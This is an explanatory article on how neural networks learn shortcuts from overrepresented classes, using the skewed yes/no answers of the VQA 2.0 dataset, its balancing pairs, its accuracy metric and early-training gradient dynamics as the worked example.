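# Shortcuts that neural networks learn from an overrepresented class, with the yes/no answers of VQA 2.0 as the example

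## What is a shortcut, and how can an overrepresented class create one?

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like a model's training data but fails when a superficial regularity in that data no longer holds. Overrepresented classes are a common source of shortcuts. When one label or a small set of labels fills much of a training set, a neural network can score well by predicting those labels from slight cues, without learning the intended task. VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about photographs, is a well-documented case. The answer to 38% of its questions is "yes" or "no".

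### Classification and visual question answering

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "pneumonia" and "healthy" for chest X-rays. A neural network typically computes a probability for every class and predicts the most probable one. It learns from examples already labelled with their correct class. A formula called the loss gives each prediction a penalty. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class, so the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps to lower the average penalty over the training set.

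The loss is an average over examples, so a class that supplies nine tenths of the examples also supplies nine tenths of the terms. The loss also depends only on the network's answer, not on how the network reached it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a network that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird, so the training objective does not rule out an answer based on the water in the background.

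In visual question answering (VQA), a model takes a photograph and a question in ordinary English and gives a short answer. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first version of the dataset, with answers from ten different people for each question. Its metric, VQA accuracy, gives an answer min(1, n/3) points, where n is the number of annotators who gave that answer, so an answer gets full marks if at least three annotators gave it.

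Annotators could write any answer to a question about a photograph, but about 89% of the answers were single words, so it is practical to treat the task as classification. Agrawal and colleagues had their model choose among the 1,000 most frequent answers, which covered 82.67% of all answers in the training and validation data. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes the model that won the 2017 challenge on VQA 2.0. Its 3,129 candidate answers are the correct answers that occur more than eight times in the training set. About 7% of the training questions have no correct answer among these candidates. The network converts the question and the image into lists of numbers, multiplies the two lists element by element, and uses the result to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each candidate. "Yes" and "candles" are both single candidates,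 but "yes" occurs far more often.

### Class imbalance and the accuracy paradox

Class imbalance means that some labels occur far more often than others in the training data. In a two-class problem, the larger class is called the majority class and the smaller one the minority class. A class's prior, or base rate, is its frequency before considering any particular input. For VQA, the answer prior P(A) is how often each answer occurs across the whole dataset, regardless of the question or image.

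Suppose that 990 of 1,000 patients do not have a disease. A program that prints "negative" for everybody scores 99%, yet it finds none of the ten sick patients. A second program finds nine of the ten but raises 20 false alarms, so it scores 97.9%. Accuracy ranks the first program higher, even though it is useless for detecting the disease. Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014), in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, discuss this accuracy paradox and call the first kind of program a majority classifier. The paradox is milder on VQA 2.0, where "yes" is the most common answer but not the answer to most questions. Printing "yes" every time still scores about 24%.

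Trained networks show a weaker form of the same problem. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained networks on 30 imbalanced two-class datasets and scored each class separately. Overall test accuracy was generally high, but it mainly reflected the majority class, and accuracy on the minority class was lower. In one dataset of computer-network attacks, however, the network learned both classes equally well, even though majority examples outnumbered minority examples by about 110 to 1. The two classes in that dataset lie far apart, so the class of almost any input is clear from the input itself. These datasets are small and tabular, unlike photographs and English questions, but the exception shows that imbalanced labels do not by themselves make a network learn the minority class less well.

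### What makes a rule a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and works on new examples of the same sort, but fails on examples that differ systematically. Most rules a network could implement don't even fit the training data. Overfitted rules fit it but fail on new examples of the same sort. The intended solution works on those and on examples that differ systematically.

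The definition therefore depends on two kinds of test. An in-distribution test uses examples from the same source and in the same proportions as the training data, usually because both sets come from a random split of one collection. An out-of-distribution test deliberately breaks some regularity of the training data. The change that matters most for VQA is in how often each answer occurs.

A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues illustrates the difference. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right, so nothing in the data indicated whether the network was meant to use shape or location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the layout no longer matched the category, its accuracy fell to that of random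 guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape.

The rule "always negative" meets the same definition. It is 99% accurate on any test with 99 negatives in 100, but only 50% accurate on a balanced one. Geirhos and colleagues also call it a shortcut strategy when a model concentrates on the majority group in a dataset and accepts high error rates on underrepresented groups. They mention this in passing in a paragraph on fairness, and support it with citations but no experiment.

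The simplest shortcut is to always give the most common answer. More often, the network uses a cue to choose which base rate to apply. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there, so it could predict reasonably well while having learned little about pneumonia. In VQA, the opening words of the question can serve as this kind of cue. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016), which introduced VQA 2.0, reports that in the original dataset, answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a" without looking at the image gives a VQA accuracy of 87%.

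### Why an ordinary test does not reveal it

If 90 of 100 questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", a model that always outputs "yes" scores 90%. A model that uses the photograph and is right 90% of the time, whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", gets the same score. A larger test set from the same source would measure both scores more precisely, but they would still be about equal. On a test with 50 "yes" and 50 "no" answers, the first model drops to 50% and the second stays at 90%.

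Choosing a model by its in-distribution accuracy can mean choosing the one that does worse when the data changes. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a given numerical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the scale of those values doesn't affect the algorithms' performance, but it does change many of the descriptive features that the prediction model receives. A model with access to all features reached an R² (the share of variation that its predictions account for) of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both.

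The correct answers in this experiment provably stay the same, so the drop can only come from the model's use of irrelevant information. Tanaka and colleagues turn this into a definition. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and define shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in later use it carries none.

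### Three imbalances that are easy to confuse

A dataset can have an imbalance of labels, a correlation between a cue and a label, and an imbalance between groups of examples all at once, and people often use one name for all three. The table shows how they differ, using three invented sets of 100 photographs of cats and dogs. The 88% in the middle row comes from a real training set described in *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), where 88% of the cat pictures are indoors and 88% of the dog pictures are outdoors.

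| What is skewed | Cats indoors | Cats outdoors | Dogs indoors | Dogs outdoors | Score of "always cat" | Score of "indoors means cat, outdoors means dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% |
| Cue and label correlate | 44 | 6 | 6 | 44 | 50% | 88% |
| Groups only | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 50% |

When the labels are skewed, a network can score well by always giving the most common answer. When the labels are balanced but correlated with the background, a constant answer does no better than chance, but the network can predict the label from the background. Neither shortcut helps in the last row, but the network sees only ten outdoor pictures there, so it may handle outdoor scenes badly.

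Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, express the same separation in a formula. Let y be the label, c the core features that really define it, and a an attribute such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

The first factor is the evidence from the core features. The second equals 1 when the attribute gives no further information about the label, and moves away from 1 when the two correlate. The last is the class prior. A skew in the labels changes the last factor and a misleading cue changes the second, but a network's output shows only their product. Real datasets often combine more than one type of skew, as do six of the twelve that Yang and colleagues examined. In Waterbirds, a standard test set of birds on land and water backgrounds, the largest combination of bird and background makes up 73%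 of the training set and the smallest 1.2%. The distinction also matters in practice because the 20 training methods they compared improved robustness to some types of shift and not to others.

In VQA, the wording of the question plays the role of the background. The conditional answer distribution P(A|Q) is how often each answer occurs for a given question or its opening words. The language prior is the regularity between wording and answer that lets a model guess without the image. Goyal and colleagues stress that evening out P(A) would not remove this prior. In the original dataset, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, while the answer to "Is the man standing" is "no" 69% of the time. Such opposite skews can cancel out in the overall count, but a model can still use them to guess the answer to each question.

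A correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses the term. *UNMASK* (2026), which covers text classifiers, likewise allows that a model may exploit only some of the available correlations. Which correlations count as spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water behind the bird would be the relevant feature. Similarly, a model that infers from "Is there a" that the answer must be "yes" or "no" has correctly identified a polar question, one that admits only those two answers. The model is at fault only if it also chooses between the two from the wording, without using the photograph.

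### When it is right to use a prior

Using base rates is still legitimate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two classes after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose "yes" is right for 90% of some kind of question, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the photograph is too blurred to help, the best answer is "yes" with 90% confidence. If the photograph is clear, and what it shows is 99 times more likely when the answer is "no", the odds become 9 to 99 and the probability of "yes" falls to about 8%. A model that weighs the two properly relies on the prior only to the extent that the evidence is weak. Doctors also weigh both, since the same symptoms are more likely to mean flu in flu season, as *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) notes.

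A sound prior can become outdated. In the flu example, once the season ends, the old base rate overstates how common the disease is. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a simple correction for cases where the class frequencies change but each class still looks the way it did. It multiplies each predicted probability by the new frequency of that class divided by the old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If "yes" and "no" become equally common, the correction lowers the predicted probability of "yes" from 90% to 50% for the blurred photograph and from 8% to 1% for the clear one. The correction requires reliable probabilities and an estimate of the new frequencies, but no retraining.

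Reweighting cannot help a model that answers from the prior instead of the image. Such a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for both the blurred photograph and the clear one, and reweighting changes both to 50%. The information in the clear photograph never reached the output, so reweighting the output cannot recover it.

Some evidence suggests that VQA models rely partly on the prior. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (2020) reports tests of several models on increasingly rare question-answer pairs. Accuracy on the rarest pairs was about 30 points below overall accuracy. This gap alone does not prove that the prior is the cause, because networks also have fewer examples of rare pairs to learn from.

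## How skewed are the answers in VQA 2.0?

VQA 2.0 has 443,757 questions for training, 214,354 for validation and 447,793 for testing, according to the VQA download page. Yes/no answers make up about the same share of the dataset as in VQA 1.0, the first version, but "yes" is now only slightly more common than "no". The wording of a question is still correlated with its answer, though less strongly than in VQA 1.0.

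### Polar answers against all others

*P ≈ NP, at least in Visual Question Answering* (Jolly, Palacio et al., 2020) reports that 38% of the questions in VQA 2.0 are polar (yes/no), with "yes" the answer to about 19% of all questions and "no" to another 19%. The remaining 62% are spread over the 3,127 other answers that the paper's model could choose from, or about 0.02% per answer. (The paper prints 2%, but 3,127 answers at 2% each would add up to more than 6,000%.) In the training set, about 84,000 questions have the answer "yes", while the average non-polar answer has fewer than 90, a ratio of nearly 1,000 to 1.

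The answers other than "yes" and "no" are also very uneven in frequency. Agrawal and colleagues list the ten most common answers in VQA 1.0 as "yes", "no", "2", "1", "white", "3", "red", "blue", "4" and "green". In their review of the field, *Visual Question Answering*, Kafle and Kanan (2016) found that the top ten made up 51% of all answers, although the dataset had nearly 106,000 distinct ones. "Yes" and "no" made up about 38% of all answers, so the other eight made up about 13%. Even "2", the most common number, was the answer to only about 3% of the questions.

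A question counts as polar if its most common answer is "yes" or "no", however it is worded. The wording usually matches the answer, but Kafle and Kanan show an exception. When asked "Why would you say this woman is strong?", five of the ten annotators answered "yes", which made it the most common answer.

The large share of polar questions comes from how Agrawal and colleagues collected the questions. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write three questions per photograph. They asked workers to stump a "smart robot" that could already recognise objects and scenes, but allowed polar questions. Jolly and colleagues say that datasets that rely on human annotators end up with many polar questions because these are easier to obtain than others, but they offer no measurement of this. Visual Genome, another large dataset of questions about photographs,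 excludes polar questions to encourage more complex ones. Goyal and colleagues did not try to reduce the polar share, which was already 38% in VQA 1.0, when they built VQA 2.0.

### "Yes" against "no"

In VQA 1.0, "yes" made up 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions. In VQA 2.0, "yes" and "no" are almost equally common. Jolly and colleagues call their distribution uniform, and Goyal and colleagues report a much more balanced split for question types such as "is the", "are" and "does". "Yes" is still the most common answer in the training set.

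### Answers once the question is known

Even when answers are evenly split overall, they can be heavily skewed for particular questions. In VQA 1.0, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting with "How many". Kafle and Kanan found that "green" was the majority answer for 70 of the 73 questions that asked "What color are the trees?"

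A dataset can have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers even if the answers to each question are skewed. For example, it might contain 100 "Is there a clock" questions, 98% of them answered "yes", and 253 "Is the man standing" questions, 69% of them answered "no", the same percentages as in VQA 1.0. It would have about 176 "yes" answers and 177 "no" answers, so always answering "yes" would score about 50%. A model that answered "yes" about clocks and "no" about standing men would score about 77% without looking at the images. Goyal and colleagues therefore set out to balance P(A|Q), the probability of each answer given the question, so that the answer has to depend partly on the image.

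The answers tend to be more skewed when more of the question is known. Agrawal and colleagues tested a rule that gives the most common answer for each question type, defined by the question's first few words. On the yes/no questions of VQA 1.0, it scored 71.03%, barely above the 70.81% for always answering "yes", presumably because "yes" was the most common answer to nearly every type of yes/no question. A network given the whole question but not the image scored about 78%.

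*Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) grouped yes/no questions about cartoon scenes by their first four words. Agrawal and colleagues had collected the cartoon data alongside the photographs. Always answering "yes" scored 68.67%, and giving the most common answer for each question's first four words scored 75.11%. "Yes" scored 97.21% on questions that began "is there a fire", and "no" scored 98.18% on the 22 questions that began "are there leaves on".

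### Why the wording gives the answer away

The main explanation for these skews is visual priming. The workers were looking at the image when they wrote their questions, and people tend to ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture when they can see one. The prior therefore reflects the workers' habits rather than how common the objects are. Suppose 5 of every 100 photographs contain a clock. If workers asked about clocks without seeing the photographs, the answer would be "yes" about 5% of the time. If they ask almost only when they have noticed a clock, it can be "yes" 98% of the time.

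Priming can also favour "no". Zhang and colleagues point out that people ask whether a tree has leaves when the leaves are missing. People don't ask this about trees in full leaf, even though many more scenes show them. *BinaryVQA* (2023), which presents a test set of yes/no questions, gives priming as a partial cause of the surplus of "yes" in VQA datasets generally.

Other skews come from the images. The clipart library used for the cartoon scenes contained no rain and no open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" was always "no". Most bananas in photographs are yellow because most bananas are yellow, and a model can reasonably apply that prior to new photographs. A prior that comes from visual priming is less likely to carry over, because some users may not see the image before they ask. Agrawal and colleagues name helping visually impaired people as a use for VQA, and someone who cannot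 see a photograph cannot choose questions by what is visible in it.

The evidence for priming comes mostly from patterns in the answers rather than from an experiment comparing questions written with and without sight of the image. A result from Agrawal and colleagues also fits this explanation. People who answered the questions without seeing the photographs scored 67.60% on yes/no questions, slightly below the 70.81% for always answering "yes", although the two figures come from different test splits. Common sense was evidently a poor guide to which questions the workers had chosen to ask.

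### How Goyal and colleagues built the pairs

Zhang and colleagues first tried complementary pairs on the cartoon scenes. They showed workers a scene and a yes/no question, and asked them to flip the answer by changing the scene as little as possible. If the question was "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. Photographs are much harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues had workers look for a second photograph instead.

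Goyal and colleagues started from a question in VQA 1.0, its photograph and its answer. They used VGGNet, an image-recognition network, to convert every photograph into a list of numbers, and measured how different two photographs were by the distance between their lists. A worker then saw the question, its answer and the 24 photographs closest to the original, and had to pick one for which the question made sense but the answer was different. A question made sense if whatever it assumed was true of the new photograph, so "What is the woman doing?" required a visible woman. The researchers tested workers on this rule beforehand. If none of the 24 photographs would do, the worker could select "not possible".

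Next, ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph. Their most common answer became the correct one, whatever the first worker had intended. This process added about 195,000 question-photograph pairs to the training set, 93,000 to the validation set and 191,000 to the test set, which almost doubled the dataset.

A model that ignores the photograph must give the same answer to both questions in a pair, so it gets at most one right if the correct answers differ. If every question had a partner with the opposite answer, 98 "yes" and 2 "no" answers about clocks would become 100 of each. The two photographs should also be similar. If the original showed a street with a clock and its partner a beach without one, a model could tell them apart by the sand without finding the clock.

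### What the pairs leave unbalanced

Workers selected "not possible" for 22% of the questions in VQA 1.0, or about 135,000. Sometimes the object in question was so small in the original photograph that similar photographs did not contain it. In other cases the required answer was too rare, as when a worker had to find a banana that was not yellow. Goyal and colleagues doubt that a longer list of photographs would solve this completely, since the whole collection may contain no picture for which the answer to "is the woman flying?" is "yes". Some of the questions with the most skewed answers were therefore left unpaired.

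In about 9% of cases, the new photograph still had the same answer as the old one. Either the first worker had made a mistake, or the ten later workers interpreted the photograph differently.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of "yes" answers among polar questions in VQA 2.0. Of every 100 polar questions in VQA 1.0, about 59 have the answer "yes". If 78 of the 100 receive a partner and 9% of the partners have the same answer as the original, the partners add about 33 "yes" answers, for a total of 92 out of 178, or 52%. The estimate assumes that polar questions lacked a suitable partner as often as other questions did, but it agrees with the nearly even split that Jolly and colleagues report.

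Goyal and colleagues measured the change in P(A|Q) with entropy, which is low when one answer dominates and high when many answers are about equally common. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A split of 98% to 2% has an entropy of 0.14 bits, a split of 69% to 31% has 0.89 bits, and an even split between two answers has 1 bit. Goyal and colleagues calculated the entropy for each question type and averaged the results, giving more weight to common types. The average rose 56% from VQA 1.0 to VQA 2.0. Because it combines polar and non-polar types, it does not show how much the polar questions contributed to the rise. A question type can also be balanced as a whole while some questions within it remain skewed. Goyal and colleagues describe the language bias as reduced but not eliminated.

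### Why always answering "yes" scores 61%

If "yes" and "no" are nearly even, always answering "yes" should be right for about half of the yes/no questions. Goyal and colleagues report that it scores 61.20% on the test set of VQA 2.0. The score is probably higher because, under the VQA accuracy metric, both "yes" and "no" can get full marks on the same question.

The formula min(1, n/3) is a simplification. The official version leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, scores the answer against the other nine, and averages the ten results. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) writes this as

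Acc(a) = (1/10) Σₖ min(1, nₖ/3),

where nₖ is the number of annotators other than annotator k who gave answer a. Under this formula, an answer earns 0.3 points if one annotator gave it, 0.6 for two, 0.9 for three, and the full point for four or more. It makes no difference how many annotators gave the opposite answer.

Kafle and Kanan give the example "Would you like to fly in that?", which six annotators answered "no" and four answered "yes". The majority answer is "no", but a model that outputs "yes" also gets full marks. *Visual Question* (2016) lists subjective questions like this among the reasons annotators disagree, along with photographs that do not show enough to settle the answer.

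Such conflicts were common in VQA 1.0. Kafle and Kanan found that for more than 13% of the yes/no questions in its public training and validation data, more than three annotators answered "yes" and more than three answered "no". "Yes" was the majority answer to 58% of the yes/no questions, but always answering "yes" scored 71%. They attribute this inflated score partly to the surplus of "yes" answers and partly to the metric.

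Agrawal and colleagues report human agreement of about 96% on polar questions. This is compatible with so much conflict because they measured agreement with the same metric. If five annotators answer "yes" and five answer "no", each has four others who gave the same answer, so all ten get full marks.

The same effect occurs with cartoon scenes, where always answering "no" scored 63.85% on the balanced test set of Zhang and colleagues. They explain that scores can exceed 50% because VQA accuracy gives partial credit when annotators disagree.

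For VQA 2.0 the explanation remains an inference, because Kafle and Kanan counted conflicting answers only in VQA 1.0, but the numbers are consistent with it. Always answering "yes" scored 12 points more than the share of "yes" answers in VQA 1.0, and it scores 9 points more than the estimated share of 52% in VQA 2.0. To produce that 9-point gap, "yes" would need an average score of only about 0.2 on questions where the majority answered "no", and it scores 0.3 on such a question if just one annotator answered "yes".

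The official documentation does not include a count of such disagreements, but the public annotations contain all ten answers to each training and validation question. Anyone could check the explanation by counting how often "yes" is the majority answer and measuring how much credit it earns when it is not. If the metric is responsible, always answering "no" should also score well above 50%. For VQA models' scores on yes/no questions, 61% is a better baseline than 50%.

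### Training on one version and testing on the other

To find out whether models had relied on the skews in VQA 1.0, Goyal and colleagues trained existing models on one version of the dataset and tested them on the validation set of the same or the other version. The models included MCB (Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling), which had won the 2016 VQA challenge, and HieCoAtt (Hierarchical Co-attention), which learns which parts of the question and the image to weight most heavily. Because VQA 2.0 is nearly twice as large as VQA 1.0, they also trained the models on half of VQA 2.0 to separate the effects of balance and size.

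| Training data | Test data | MCB, yes/no | MCB, number | MCB, other | HieCoAtt, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 1.0 | VQA 1.0 | 81.20% | 34.80% | 51.19% | 79.99% |
| VQA 1.0 | VQA 2.0 | 70.40% | 31.61% | 47.90% | 67.62% |
| Half of VQA 2.0 | VQA 2.0 | 74.89% | 34.69% | 47.43% | 70.93% |
| All of VQA 2.0 | VQA 2.0 | 77.37% | 36.66% | 51.23% | 71.80% |

MCB's accuracy was 10.8 points lower on the balanced test than on the unbalanced one for yes/no questions, but only about 3 points lower for the others. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the models had exploited language biases, especially for yes/no questions. However, the balanced test is also visually harder, because it contains pairs of similar photographs that a model must tell apart, so the drop alone is weaker evidence for this conclusion.

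The results for half of VQA 2.0 are more informative because the test is the same as in the row above and the training set is about as large as that of VQA 1.0. MCB scores 4.5 points higher on polar questions, and visual difficulty cannot explain that gain, since both models were tested on the same photographs. Training on all of VQA 2.0 adds another 2.5 points, which Goyal and colleagues take as a sign that the models still had too little data.

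Always answering "yes" scored 70.81% on polar questions in VQA 1.0 and 61.20% in VQA 2.0, a drop almost as large as MCB's. After training on VQA 1.0, MCB beat this constant answer by about 10 points on VQA 1.0 and 9 on VQA 2.0. Training on all of VQA 2.0 raised its margin to about 16 points. These margins are approximate because the constant-answer scores come from different test splits than MCB's.

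Goyal and colleagues did not report how a model trained on balanced data performs on the unbalanced test, but Zhang and colleagues did for their cartoon scenes, using training sets of similar size. Their model scored 79.20% on the unbalanced test after training on unbalanced data and 72.80% after training on balanced data. The order reversed on the balanced test, where the scores were 68.08% and 74.65%. Someone who used only the unbalanced test would have chosen the model that was worse at telling similar scenes apart.

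## Why does a network learn the frequent answer before it learns to look?

A network can lower its loss without using the question or the photograph, by making "yes" and "no" more probable for every input. Learning to use the photograph takes longer, because the correct answer for the same photograph can be "yes" or "no" depending on the question. Once the network has learned which answers usually follow which wording, using the photograph can reduce only the remaining loss, which is very small for questions with the most skewed answers.

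### The first steps of training

The model of Jolly and colleagues, like most classifiers, computes a score zₖ for each candidate answer k and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The score is a weighted sum of features that earlier layers compute from the question and the photograph, plus a constant bₖ, called the answer's bias. The bias is the same for every input, so raising it makes the network more likely to give that answer to any question about any photograph.

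Training changes each weight and bias according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises when that number increases. Gradient descent, the simplest procedure, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each number. For one example with correct answer y, the cross-entropy loss is

−ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Its derivative with respect to bₖ is pₖ − 1 if k is the correct answer and pₖ if it is not. Averaging over the training set gives

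gradient on bₖ = (average predicted probability of k) − (frequency of k).

Suppose an untrained network gives each of the 3,129 candidate answers the same probability, about 0.0003. "Yes" is the answer to about 19% of the questions, so the gradient on its bias is 0.0003 − 0.19, or about −0.19, and "no" has the same gradient. The other 3,127 answers have an average frequency of about 0.0002, so their average gradient is about +0.0001. The first training step therefore raises the biases of "yes" and "no" about 1,600 times as much as it lowers the average bias of the other answers. Some of those other answers also rise. For example, "2", the answer to about 3% of the questions in VQA 1.0, would rise about a sixth as fast as "yes".

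The gradient on an answer's bias reaches zero when the average predicted probability of that answer equals its frequency. A network that could change only its biases would end up outputting the answer frequencies, P(A), for every input.

The weights on the features also depend on class frequency. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, derive the gradient for a softmax classifier with a single layer and all weights at zero. For class k it is

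x̄/c − πₖ x̄ₖ,

where c is the number of classes, πₖ the frequency of class k, x̄ the average input and x̄ₖ the average input within class k. (The paper prints it with the opposite sign.) If two classes are equally common and their average inputs are the same, their weights receive the same first update, so that update cannot help to tell them apart.

"Yes" and "no" come close to this case. Suppose half of the photographs show a clock and half show a dog. For each kind of photograph, half of the questions ask "Is there a clock?" and half ask "Is there a dog?" The answer is then "yes" to half of the questions about each kind. A feature that detects clocks doesn't help the network predict the answer until the network combines it with what the question asks. The network can learn how often the answer is "yes" without combining the two, and it can learn a skew tied to the opening words from the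 question alone.

The uniform start is a simplification. *Initial Guessing Bias* (2023) reports that untrained networks can already favour some classes, and that this affects early learning. Some VQA models, including the winner of the 2017 challenge, also score each answer separately between 0 and 1 instead of using softmax. With the corresponding form of cross-entropy, the formula for the bias gradient is the same, but each answer starts near 0.5. The biases still move the scores towards the answer frequencies, which are 0.19 for "yes" and 0.0002 for the average rare answer.

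### How far the loss falls without the image

Treating all 3,127 non-polar answers as equally frequent makes the size of this early gain easy to calculate. The losses below are in nats, the unit of entropy and cross-entropy calculated with natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

| What the network has learned | Loss on polar questions | Loss on non-polar questions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
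| Nothing (uniform guess) | 8.05 | 8.05 | 8.05 |
| How often each answer occurs | 1.66 | 8.53 | 5.92 |
| Also whether the question is polar | 0.69 | 8.05 | 5.25 |

A uniform guess costs ln 3,129, or 8.05 nats. A network that outputs P(A) gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.19 each and every other answer about 0.0002, so its average loss is

0.38 × (−ln 0.19) + 0.62 × (−ln 0.0002) ≈ 5.92.

If the network also recognises yes/no questions by their wording, it can divide its probability between "yes" and "no" for those questions and among the 3,127 other answers for the rest. The average loss then drops to 5.25, about a third below its initial value, even though the network hasn't used the photograph.

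Learning P(A) raises the network's loss on non-polar questions from 8.05 to 8.53 nats, but lowers its loss on polar questions by more than 6 nats, so the average loss falls. Learning to recognise polar questions then reverses the increase on non-polar questions.

Some non-polar answers are more common than others in real data, so a network can lower its loss more by learning frequencies than the table shows. If the eight most common non-polar answers make up 13% of all answers, as in VQA 1.0, the loss after learning P(A) is about 5.5 instead of 5.92. The stages also overlap in real training, since a network can begin to use the question's wording while its biases are still changing.

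In the last row, polar questions contribute 0.26 of the 5.25 nats of loss, or 5%, although they make up 38% of the dataset. The rest comes from non-polar questions, and the network can also remove much of it without using the photograph, for example by learning to answer "What color" questions with a color.

### What the image can still earn

The lowest average loss a network can reach from the question alone is the conditional entropy H(A|Q), which is the entropy of the answers to each question, averaged over all questions. With the photograph V as well, the lowest possible loss is H(A|Q, V). The most that the photograph can add to a network that has fully learned P(A|Q) is therefore

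H(A|Q) − H(A|Q, V) ≤ H(A|Q).

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. For a yes/no question with evenly split answers, the most a network can gain by looking at the image is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If one answer is right 69% of the time, as "no" was for "Is the man standing" in VQA 1.0, the limit is 0.62 nats, about a tenth lower. If "yes" is right 98% of the time, as for "Is there a clock", the limit is 0.10 nats, about 86% lower than for evenly split answers.

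A network that gives "yes" a probability of 98% has a loss of 3.9 nats when the answer is "no" and 0.02 nats when it is "yes". Since only 2 in 100 questions have the answer "no", they add only 0.08 nats to the average loss. The gradient also shrinks, because the predicted probability of "yes" differs from the correct value of 0 or 1 by an average of 0.04, compared with 0.5 for evenly split answers. The signal from which the network could learn to find clocks is therefore about 13 times weaker.

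H(A|Q) is an upper limit on how much the photograph can lower the loss once the network has learned P(A|Q). The actual reduction is smaller if the photograph is unclear or the annotators disagree, because some uncertainty then remains even for a network that uses the photograph perfectly. Early in training, before the network has learned P(A|Q), the photograph could lower the loss by more than this limit. Even when the reduction is small, the network may still learn to use the photograph. Ignoring it raises the average loss only slightly, but how easily the network can learn each cue also matters.

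The complementary pairs in VQA 2.0 raise this limit. Complete pairing would raise it from 0.10 to 0.69 nats for the clock questions. Goyal and colleagues reported a 56% increase in average entropy, so the limit rose by the same proportion for a model that knows only the question type.

### Evidence that networks learn label frequencies first

The optimal constant solution is the output that gives the lowest loss when a network must respond identically to every input. For VQA with softmax and cross-entropy, it is the answer distribution, P(A). In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on handwritten digits. Each digit had several labels, and some labels applied to many digits. Early in training, the networks' outputs changed in the same way for every image and moved close to the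 label frequencies. The outputs began to differ between digits only later.

Rubruck and colleagues prove that this phase must occur in linear networks with bias terms, trained with squared error on sufficiently symmetric data. A linear network has no nonlinear step between its layers, so the proof does not cover VQA models, but their experiments include nonlinear networks, other loss functions and photographs.

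The image-recognition networks still went through the early phase without bias terms. The phase disappeared when the researchers placed each digit in its own part of a larger image, so that different digits shared no pixels. Features common to all inputs can evidently have the same effect as a bias term. Photographs share many features with one another, as do English questions, so a VQA model without bias terms would probably still learn the answer frequencies early.

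Rubruck and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. They trained volunteers for three days to match planets with plants, and early on the volunteers chose the most widely shared labels too readily. A second group gave the same result.

### How a majority class can set back a minority

With two classes, each step of gradient descent follows the sum of their gradients, and the larger class usually contributes more. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, work out when such a step also helps the minority. For a small enough step, the minority's loss falls only if

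1 + C cos α > 0,

where C is the length of the majority's gradient divided by the length of the minority's, and α is the angle between them. If the two gradients are equally long, any angle below 180° will do. If the majority's is 60 times as long, the angle must be below about 91°. Even a slight conflict between the classes then makes the minority worse.

Francazi and colleagues observed this in a network trained on 60 majority examples for every minority example. Within the first epoch, or pass through the training set, the network classified all majority examples correctly and no minority examples. It began to learn the minority only after the majority's gradient had shrunk. When the researchers rescaled the two gradients to equal length, the initial drop in minority accuracy disappeared. After about 200 epochs, the rescaled version had surpassed the best result that ordinary gradient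 descent achieved in 3,500.

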